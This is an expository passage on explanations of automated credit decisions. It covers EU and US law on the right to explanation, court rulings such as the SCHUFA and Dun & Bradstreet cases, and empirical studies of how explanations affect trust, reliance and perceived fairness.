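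Personal circumstances can create further gaps in the advice people get. In a case study with partly artificial loan data, *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) accounted for limits on what each person could change. When these limits were linked to race, non-white women got advice that was less plausible and harder to follow.

A group can also bear a greater burden because its members are refused more often, even when the average cost of recourse for refused people is the same in both groups. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) measures this burden by multiplying the average cost for a group's refused members by the share of the group that is refused. Suppose every refused applicant has to pay off €5,000, and the bank refuses 20% of group A and 40% of group B. The cost per refused person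 is the same, but the average over all applicants is €1,000 in group A and €2,000 in group B.

Barrainkua and colleagues also calculate a *social burden*, which counts only people who would have repaid the original loan. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 10% of such people in group A and 30% in group B, and each person refused must pay off €5,000 of debt to be approved. The average burden is then €500 in group A and €1,500 in group B. The people wrongly refused would do better to contest the decision than to spend the €5,000, but they can't tell from advice about paying off debt that the bank made a mistake.

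## What explanation does the law require, and what does it achieve?

A bank that refuses someone a loan can usually choose how to explain the refusal, within legal limits. In the European Union these limits come from data protection law, consumer credit law and the AI Act. In the United States they come mainly from a law against discrimination in lending.

### When does a credit score count as a decision?

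The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

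Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in its preamble, which isn't binding, so legal scholars disagreed for years about whether a right to explanation existed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle whose decision needs explaining. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

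If the Court had accepted this last argument, she could not have forced anyone to give her a useful explanation. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain because it had decided nothing, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Applicants would have the same problem with the bank that refuses everyone whose risk index from a data broker exceeds 50. The Court avoided this by ruling that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

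Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. But the ruling doesn't help someone whose loan officer gave the score only modest weight.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the main ruling on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The bureau told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing.

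An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that CK had not received enough information to understand her score. Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had already done enough. She went to court again. A court-appointed expert thought she needed at least her own data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the bureau would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

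More than five years after CK's first victory, the CJEU chose a less technical standard. It held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. She had to be able to understand which of her data the bureau had used, however complicated the calculation was. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the bureau used them.

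The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does. If the Austrian court confirmed that her actual profile differed from the favourable one she had received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case.

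The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, but CK may be unable to check for herself whether an explanation is faithful. If checking would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, she may have to rely on an authority or court to do it. A faithful explanation can also leave out a lot. The bank with the published scorecard could tell its applicant that it used her income, debt and district, and that a debt below €6,000 would have led to approval. Both statements are true, but she would not learn from them that her district lowered her score by six points.

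### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Under Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, consumers can ask for human intervention whenever an assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision was not solely automated. Human intervention includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Consumers can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the decision. Member states have had to apply these rules since 20 November 2026.

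Article 18 also limits what lenders may consider. They must use relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Whether a postal district qualifies is debatable. The German law that the CJEU considered in the SCHUFA case let lenders use address data if they also used other data and notified the person beforehand. Bitkom (2026), a German industry association, objected to a draft law that would ban address data from scoring without exception. Such a ban would remove the six-point gap from the bank's scorecard, whereas an explanation could only make it visible.

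The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. This could help a bank's staff, but it gives the applicant no rights. Article 86 gives affected people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

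Amendments in 2026 postponed the requirements for credit-scoring systems, including Article 13, until December 2027. The EU did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, but that article covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so its effect until then is uncertain.

It may also add little for borrowers, because it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers it. This is right for ordinary consumer loans, but too broad as a general statement. Mortgages fall outside the directive, and the GDPR's right may not apply if a loan officer makes the real decision. Article 86 could fill that gap:

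| Refusal | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loan, fully automated | Applies | Applies | Adds little |
| Consumer loan, officer gives the score modest weight | Probably doesn't apply | Applies | Adds little |
| Mortgage, officer gives the score modest weight | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Could apply |

### Enforcement in Germany and the Netherlands

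In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the credit bureau SCHUFA keep the weights in its scoring formula secret. After the CJEU's rulings, lower courts began to disagree about how much credit bureaus had to disclose. The regional court LG Bayreuth held in *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) that a bureau must explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy did not bar this disclosure.

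Two months later, OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025) made such cases harder for consumers to win by requiring them to prove that an unlawful automated decision had taken place. The appeal court did not require the bureau to help with evidence, because the bureau didn't know how the lender made its decision either. A consumer therefore had to prove how much weight a lender gave to a score, although only the lender knew this.

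On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice upheld all four appeals by the credit bureau SCHUFA. A court in Dresden must now hear the cases again, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. But the court's written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, if the score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings against each other. It can't refuse with a general claim that this would reveal its algorithm.

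This goes further than a counterfactual. SCHUFA's types of data include payment defaults, credit use, length of credit history and sometimes addresses. An applicant could therefore find out whether her address had counted against her. The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

The four claimants still don't have the explanations they asked for. The Dresden court must check whether each score had a decisive effect. The federal judges also doubted that the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers, and they found two parts of the claimants' requests too vague.

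Regulators can act without waiting for each person to sue. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes one such case. Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which the Dutch authority handled because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

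The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practices but is appealing against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The case covers events from 2018 to 2022, so some drivers waited years for a regulator to act. The finding does not show how many of the suspicions of fraud were correct, because a fully automated decision can be unlawful even if a careful human would have reached the same result.

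### The American credit notice

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex and marital status. In 1976 it extended the Act to cover race, religion, national origin and other characteristics, and added the requirement to give reasons. A Senate committee expected lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they had to explain themselves. It also hoped applicants would learn where they fell short and be able to correct mistakes.

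The detailed rules are in Regulation B. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

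The commentary requires accuracy but little detail. A lender must disclose the actual reasons, such as the age of an applicant's car, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. As the discussion of faithfulness showed, even an accurate list depends on how the lender selects the main reasons.

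Recent changes have affected what people can do with those reasons. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against *disparate impact*, where a policy disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing this form of liability from Regulation B, and it adopted the change in 2026, leaving the duty to give reasons in place.

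Suppose a US bank tells the refused applicant that her postal district was a principal reason. Under the earlier rules, she could have argued that using districts excluded too many people from her ethnic group and that the bank had no adequate business reason to use them. Now, under Regulation B, she would have to show that the bank treated her differently because of her ethnicity, for example by deliberately using districts as a substitute for it. She gets the same information as before, but it is less useful as evidence. Mortgages are a partial exception, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact.

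### Does compliance make decisions fair?

The procedure is fairer if the bank gives the applicant an accurate explanation and a way to respond than if it refuses her without comment, but this doesn't guarantee a fair decision. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU listed safeguards that a national law must include if it authorises automated decisions. It listed preventing discriminatory effects separately from letting people express their views and challenge the decision. A bank could let the applicant challenge its decision and still discriminate against her.

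An applicant may learn little about fairness from a legally compliant notice. In one example from EU guidelines on automated decisions, a lender tells people that it regularly tests its scoring methods to make sure they remain fair, effective and unbiased. The example includes no test results, so the applicant would have to take the lender's word for this. Approval and error rates for different groups would be much better evidence, as they were in Amsterdam.

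Common explanation methods may not meet the legal standard for an individual decision. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked academics and practitioners who work on AI and law to judge explanations of an automated credit decision. The researchers chose a case between a bank and its customer because the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision would apply. The explanations included SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which show a similar applicant who got a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six.

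The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They did not agree that any one method complied with the GDPR. Their views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would let someone exercise their rights, which is also the test the CJEU adopted. Their comments also raised the problem that the bank usually chooses the explanation, though the applicant may want something different from it.

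Nine people are too few to show what most lawyers think, and people who work on AI and law probably understand SHAP better than most borrowers. The researchers also designed the study while the AI Act was still a draft, before the CJEU accepted that a counterfactual might be enough. A court today might approve an explanation that these experts considered inadequate.

A legal review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber reached a similar conclusion by a different method, comparing what European law requires of explanations in several areas, including data protection, product safety and the duty of company directors to check advice before relying on it. Each area required different properties, and existing methods did not fully provide them. In particular, users couldn't be sure the explanations were correct. A director deciding whether to trust a forecast needs some measure of its uncertainty,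 which may not help someone contest a refusal. A bank therefore can't assume that one explanation tool will satisfy all its legal duties.

### Explaining or justifying

Górski thinks better explanation tools would not solve the problem, because the law needs a justification for the decision. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, meaning how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, meaning the reasons they give for it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the result, but not to describe the brain activity or passing moods that preceded the judgment. According to Górski, explanation tools describe how the bank arrived at its decision, which is like describing the judge's brain activity.

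Górski also compares a credit score to expert evidence. Polish courts may rely on an expert but are not bound by the expert's opinion, and a judge can't justify a ruling just by reporting the expert's conclusion. A bank that relies on a credit bureau should likewise give its own reasons. He points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials accepted the results of opaque risk assessments that discriminated against families and could offer no further reason for their decisions.

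In earlier studies, Górski and his colleagues showed technical explanations to lawyers, who were unsure what to make of them. He therefore calls the idea that such explanations empower consumers a "regulatory fiction". He wants courts to read the right to explanation broadly, to include a legal justification as well as technical information.

This would give the applicant the bank's reason for using her district, which even a complete scorecard leaves out. The bank might argue that people in group B districts default more often than others with the same income and debt. She could reply that this does not justify penalising her for her neighbours' defaults.

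But a decision-maker can give a good justification that had nothing to do with the decision, as the bank would if it cited her debt when the model's output depended mainly on her district. This matters less with judges, because an appeal court can check whether the facts and the law support the ruling, whatever the judge was thinking. Most people have no legal right to a loan, so a court usually can't check a refusal against a correct answer. But the law does forbid refusing people for certain reasons, such as their ethnicity, and nobody can tell whether a lender has done so without knowing what affected the decision.

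One of Górski's own examples shows the danger. In a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, the courts let the algorithm's formula stay secret, partly because the judge had separate reasons for the sentence. The defendant received a justification but couldn't find out how the algorithm had arrived at his score.

The danger would increase if banks automated the justifications as well. Górski is working on a system in which a language model turns case data and the output of explanation tools into a justification, with logical rules to help keep it accurate. A language model can write a convincing defence of almost any refusal, so those rules would have to ensure that the justification is based on the factors the scoring model used.

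Górski's argument is stronger if the justification has to build on technical explanations, which he doesn't propose abandoning. The bank would first establish which factors affected the result and then defend its use of each one. The CJEU's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" already covers the first step. For the second, the EU guidelines recommend that organisations tell people why they consider each category of data pertinent, but as good practice rather than a duty.

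## Do explanations lead people to trust the systems that deserve it?

An explanation that satisfies a court may also convince a loan officer or an applicant that the bank's model is sound. That does harm if the model is unsound, so it matters whether explanations raise trust in general or only in systems that work.

### When trust is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that trust involves risk. A loan officer trusts a model if they believe it will do a certain job and accept that they will suffer if it doesn't. The paper calls this job a *contract*. It might be predicting defaults accurately or treating ethnic groups equally, and someone can trust a model to do one without trusting it to do the other. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can fulfill it.

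Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose an officer trusts a model because the software looks professional. The model may be accurate, since a developer with a large budget may produce both attractive software and an accurate model. But the trust is unwarranted, because the officer would trust the model just as much if someone secretly made it worse. Researchers could test for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

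People can gain warranted trust in a model by understanding its reasoning and finding that it matches their idea of good reasoning. They can also gain it from the model's results, as patients do from a doctor's long record of correct diagnoses. Explanations mostly support the first kind of trust, which requires some knowledge of the subject. A small decision tree for loan decisions gives no such grounds for trust to someone who doesn't know what makes borrowers repay.

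In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) define a system as trustworthy to a person if it works properly and that person would be justified in believing that it does. A secret but accurate lending model could therefore be trustworthy to its engineer but not to a loan applicant. On this definition, an accurate explanation can make a system more trustworthy to someone without changing the model, because it can give that person the justification they lacked. They present this as a theoretical point about justified belief, so experiments on how people feel can't refute it. They leave open which explanations would be good enough evidence.

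Kästner and colleagues advise developers to aim for trustworthiness rather than trust. Developers largely control how well a system works, while trust also depends on advertising, past experience and other people's opinions. An untrustworthy system is also likely to do harm whether or not anyone trusts it. They add that trust in a bad system may collapse once it fails. In lending, that trust could last a long time, because mistaken refusals rarely come to light.

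### What an explanation can change

Trust and trustworthiness can occur together or separately. For a loan officer who uses a model, the four combinations are:

| | The officer trusts the model | The officer doesn't trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model works well** | The officer follows good advice. An explanation may provide better grounds for doing so. | The officer ignores good advice. An explanation could correct this. |
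| **The model works badly** | The officer follows bad advice. An explanation could expose the fault or hide it. | The officer ignores bad advice. A persuasive explanation could undo this. |

An explanation can change the officer's trust in the model without affecting how well the model works. A developer might use an explanation to find a fault, but would still have to repair it.

Ferrario and Loi (2022) argue in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that an explanation fosters trust when it justifies the belief that a system is trustworthy and so leads people to rely on it without monitoring it. This saves effort if the system works, but if it doesn't, people may miss its errors because they have stopped checking.

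### Do explanations raise trust?

Kästner and colleagues quote many papers that assume explanations increase trust, then give three reasons why explanations may not. People may already trust the system completely, they may not understand the explanation, or the explanation may reveal a problem, in which case lower trust is a good result.

*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) reports a pilot experiment in which 58 people answered questions about automated refusals of home loans. Everyone saw the applicants' details. One group saw nothing else, another also saw the model's inputs ranked by importance, and a third saw the ranking and three counterfactuals. On a scale from 1 to 5, the groups rated the system's trustworthiness at 2.92, 3.39 and 3.83 respectively. Only the difference between the groups with the least and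 the most information was statistically significant.

People who thought the system had informed them fairly also tended to consider it trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect match). This doesn't show that one opinion caused the other, since someone who liked the system might have rated it highly on everything. Over half the participants were students, and Schoeffer and colleagues urged "utmost caution" because the sample was small.

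The same model produced all the refusals, so it was equally trustworthy in all three groups. The extra information described how the model worked, but not how often it was right. Participants also judged refusals given to other people and had nothing to lose, so by Jacovi and colleagues' definition their ratings did not measure trust.

The same team's larger study, *"There Is Not Enough Information"* (2022), also used an automated loan system. The amount of information affected how fairly people felt the system had informed them, and those who felt more fairly informed also considered it more trustworthy. In another loan experiment, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), average trust rose from 2.98 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones. Having an explanation influenced novices most. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that written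 commentary from a language model can also increase trust, which rose along with people's feeling that they understood the system.

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate, though it means explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also differed between studies by much more than chance would explain.

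In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians reported that explanations increased their trust in a model's predictions, and feature attributions had the largest effect. A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that clear and medically relevant explanations could increase trust, but confusing ones could have no effect or reduce it.

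### Does trust follow accuracy?

If people responded to the content of explanations, an empty explanation should have no effect. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a program that recommended food. Participants who received explanations with no real information reported about as much trust as those who received real ones. With only 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

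In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested misleading explanations. They asked 218 people to rate from 0 to 100 how well six job applicants suited a position. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a chart of how five qualifications had affected the score.

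When a score was too low, the chart was wrong in the same way. One chart listed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the CV showed it was above average. Hunsicker and colleagues expected the charts to help people notice such errors.

Participants noticed some of the wrong scores. Average trust fell from 2.97 to 2.53 on a five-point scale when the scores were wrong, so by Jacovi and colleagues' test some of the trust was warranted. Participants' own ratings also differed from the algorithm's by 27 points when it was wrong, compared with 15 when it was right. But participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. The charts made no significant difference when the scores were right.

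The effect was small, and the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis after their original hypothesis failed. The algorithm also always erred in the same direction, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to less regular mistakes. Still, people who saw the charts felt they understood the algorithm better, even though half the charts were wrong.

### Why trust and reliance need separate measurements

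Hunsicker and colleagues found that people reported almost the same trust in the algorithm with and without the charts. The harm appeared only in what people did, so asking them about their trust would not have revealed it.

People's questionnaire answers can also differ from their behaviour because they sometimes have to use a system they distrust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes other criticisms of trust questionnaires, including that they are unreliable and that people misinterpret the questions. Its experiment measured trust through behaviour instead. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values increased trust compared with no explanation, but only when participants could see all the relevant features.

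People may agree with a model because they would have made the same decision without it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Measuring how often they agree therefore doesn't show how much they rely on it. Reliance is *appropriate* if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The paper reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Attempts to improve it helped in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

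Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore count only cases where the person and the model disagree at first. They define the level of reliance as

$$\gamma=\Pr\bigl[a=y^{AI}\mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H}\bigr]$$

where $y^{H}$ is the person's initial judgment, $y^{AI}$ is the model's recommendation and $a$ is the final decision.

Suppose a loan officer and a model disagree about 100 applicants, and the model is right in 70 cases and the officer in the other 30. An officer who could always tell which was right would follow the model 70 times, a reliance level of 0.7, and make no mistakes. An officer who followed the model in 70 cases chosen at random would have the same reliance level but would be right in 58 cases on average, fewer than by following the model every time.

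Guo and colleagues distinguish between the loss caused by following a model too often or too rarely and the loss caused by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. All 42 of the second officer's mistakes come from choosing the wrong cases. Telling the officer to trust the model more or less would not address this, but a good explanation might.

In theory, a perfectly rational officer who knew how the model behaved would learn nothing from such an explanation, because it only reworks information already in the case file and the recommendation. It could still help real officers who don't know the model well or who overlook something in the file.

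### Do people make better decisions with explanations?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in performance as $g$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual results vary). People with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.64$), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone ($g=-0.23$). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

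It mattered much more who was better at the task. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people had to detect fake hotel reviews or classify pictures of birds:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations may be least useful to those who most need help spotting a model's mistakes.

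In a larger analysis published in October 2026, the same researchers used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI again did better than people alone ($g=0.53$), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone in the 171 results that allowed this comparison ($g=-0.35$). This time, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. But this finding compares different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the task. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so it can be large even if people would have done better by following the AI every time.

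A more direct test compares people who get advice with an explanation and people who get only the advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments of this kind, with 7,706 participants in total. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, about enough to move an average participant from the 50th to the 54th percentile. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the most rigorous studies, and 0.28 in those with a high risk of bias. It did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

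Some large experiments do find a benefit. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 people without medical training to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. Like the factory inspectors in the earlier experiment, they could immediately check each explanation against the material they were judging.

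### Can a test record replace an explanation?

If explanations add so little, people might do better to rely on tests of how well a system works, as several writers have argued for medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.

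In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argued that people can justifiably believe an opaque algorithm's results if there is good evidence that it is reliable, such as thorough testing and a history of successful use. They added that believing a result doesn't settle whether a doctor should act on it. The same year, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called it a "false hope" that current explanation methods could reassure doctors about decisions for individual patients, and recommended rigorous validation instead.

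According to Jacovi and colleagues, a good test record justifies trust only if the test data are correct and representative, conditions do not change much afterwards, and the test measures what people are trusting the system to do. Two cases from earlier sections show how these requirements can go unmet. Amsterdam tested its welfare model against the judgments of its own staff, which may have been biased. The American health algorithm could predict costs well and still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

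The model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia would also have passed an ordinary test, since the asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive treatment. The link would have become dangerous only when a hospital used the predictions to send asthma patients home. Researchers caught the problem beforehand because they could see what the model had learned.

In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of the test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On websites about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57%. A second classifier, trained without such misleading words, was less accurate on the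 test messages (89%) but more accurate on the websites (69%).

Anyone who chose between these classifiers by their test scores would have picked the wrong one. Testing them on the websites would have revealed this without explanations of the classifiers' decisions, but someone would first have to suspect that the test was needed. When Ribeiro and his colleagues showed explanations from both classifiers to online workers with no expertise in machine learning, most of them picked the one that did better on the websites.

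Explanations helped these workers but misled the participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' study, perhaps because the workers had to compare two models, so their whole task was to find faults. The other participants had to rate applicants, and could treat the chart as further evidence about the person. A loan officer who sees an explanation next to each application is in much the same position as the participants who rated applicants.

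## Do explanations make human decisions and judgments fairer?

A bank may let loan officers overrule its model in the hope that they will correct unfair refusals. An explanation could help them notice that the model is biased. But an officer who notices the bias may still follow the model's advice, or overrule it in the wrong cases. Researchers therefore have to measure how people judge a system's fairness separately from how fairly they decide with its help.

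### Early experiments on perceived fairness

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three studies in which people read about fictional automated decisions. A computer had refused someone a loan or a promotion, charged them more for car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight or frozen their bank account. The explanations came in four styles: feature attributions, counterfactuals, similar cases from the training data, and statistics on the outcomes of different groups.

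The style of explanation affected how just the decisions seemed mainly when the same person saw several styles. When each person saw only one style, differences between the situations obscured any effect. The second result is closer to real life, because a refused applicant normally gets a single letter. Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no best way to explain such decisions.

Jonathan Dodge and colleagues compared the same styles of explanation in 2019. According to the summary in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), explanations such as the outcomes of similar people helped participants notice unfair differences between cases. Explanations of how the model worked in general made people more confident that they understood it and more likely to see it as fair.

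Neither result shows that people judge fairness correctly. The decisions in the 2018 studies came from hypothetical systems, so participants had no actual bias to detect.

### Why a system can seem fairer without changing

People tend to rate an algorithm as fairer when its decision favours them. Someone from a group B district who scores 72 on the bank's scorecard has little reason to object to the six-point deduction for their address, because they still get the loan. The applicant who scored 60 may think the same scorecard is unfair.

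The inputs shown in an explanation also affect how fair people think an AI is. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) gave people identical recommendations about strangers' occupations, but with different explanations. Participants who saw that the AI relied on words relevant to the job rated its fairness at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54 among those who saw that it relied on words associated with gender. The recommendations came from two different models, so the lower rating may be a reasonable judgment of the procedure. But it is not evidence of worse outcomes, because both models made the same mistakes about the same people.

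A bank could exploit this without changing models. If it gave the refused applicant the anchor, which leaves out her district, instead of the SHAP values, she would probably think better of the bank.

Opinions about inputs can also change when people learn how those inputs affect a model. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people became more willing to accept sex or race as an input after learning that it made a model more accurate or its error rates more equal.

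### Judging fairness when groups differ

People may also disagree about what a fair result would be when groups have different base rates. A cancer test that always comes back negative would be 95% accurate in a group where 5% of people have cancer, and 85% accurate in a group where 15% do. The test gives everyone the same result, so the gap in accuracy comes entirely from the difference in cancer rates.

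Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied how people judge such gaps. They told participants the accuracy of separate cancer-detection models for two unnamed races, for example 88% and 78%. They left out the base rates, which they thought would be confusing. Participants then rated three possible joint systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%.

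When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, people preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, the system that kept the difference got the highest average rating. Its lead was statistically significant over the system with the average accuracy for both races, but less certain over the system with the higher accuracy for both. This preference is strange if the options are taken literally, because 88% for both races would help one group and harm nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original accuracies as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that 88% for both was possible.

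The cause of the accuracy gap also mattered to participants. They no longer clearly preferred to keep the gap if there was less training data from the race with lower accuracy. More data might have closed that gap, whereas nobody is at fault when a disease is harder to detect in one group.

The study did not test explanations of individual decisions, and its participants were mostly young and technically trained. Of the 380 people who started the survey, only 85 finished it and passed the quality checks. Still, the results suggest that a company could make the same accuracy gap look fair or unfair by choosing which background figures to publish.

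### Gendered words in job recommendations

Schoeffer and colleagues also measured what people did with the recommendations. They recruited 600 people online and asked each of them to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher. Participants earned a small bonus for every correct answer. The task resembles one in online recruitment, where software infers people's occupations to show them suitable vacancies.

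All participants saw the same AI recommendations. A third of them got no explanation, and the rest saw words highlighted by LIME. For one third, these were words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". For the other third, they were words that indicate gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife", or that only correlate with it, such as "dance" and "engineering".

The AI correctly classified eight of the 14 people. All six of its errors followed stereotypes. It mistook three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors. Unfairness here meant a difference between the shares of women and men whom participants misclassified.

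Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. Explanations based on gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points. Those based on job-related words widened it, because participants became more willing to accept that a man was a professor, whether or not he was.

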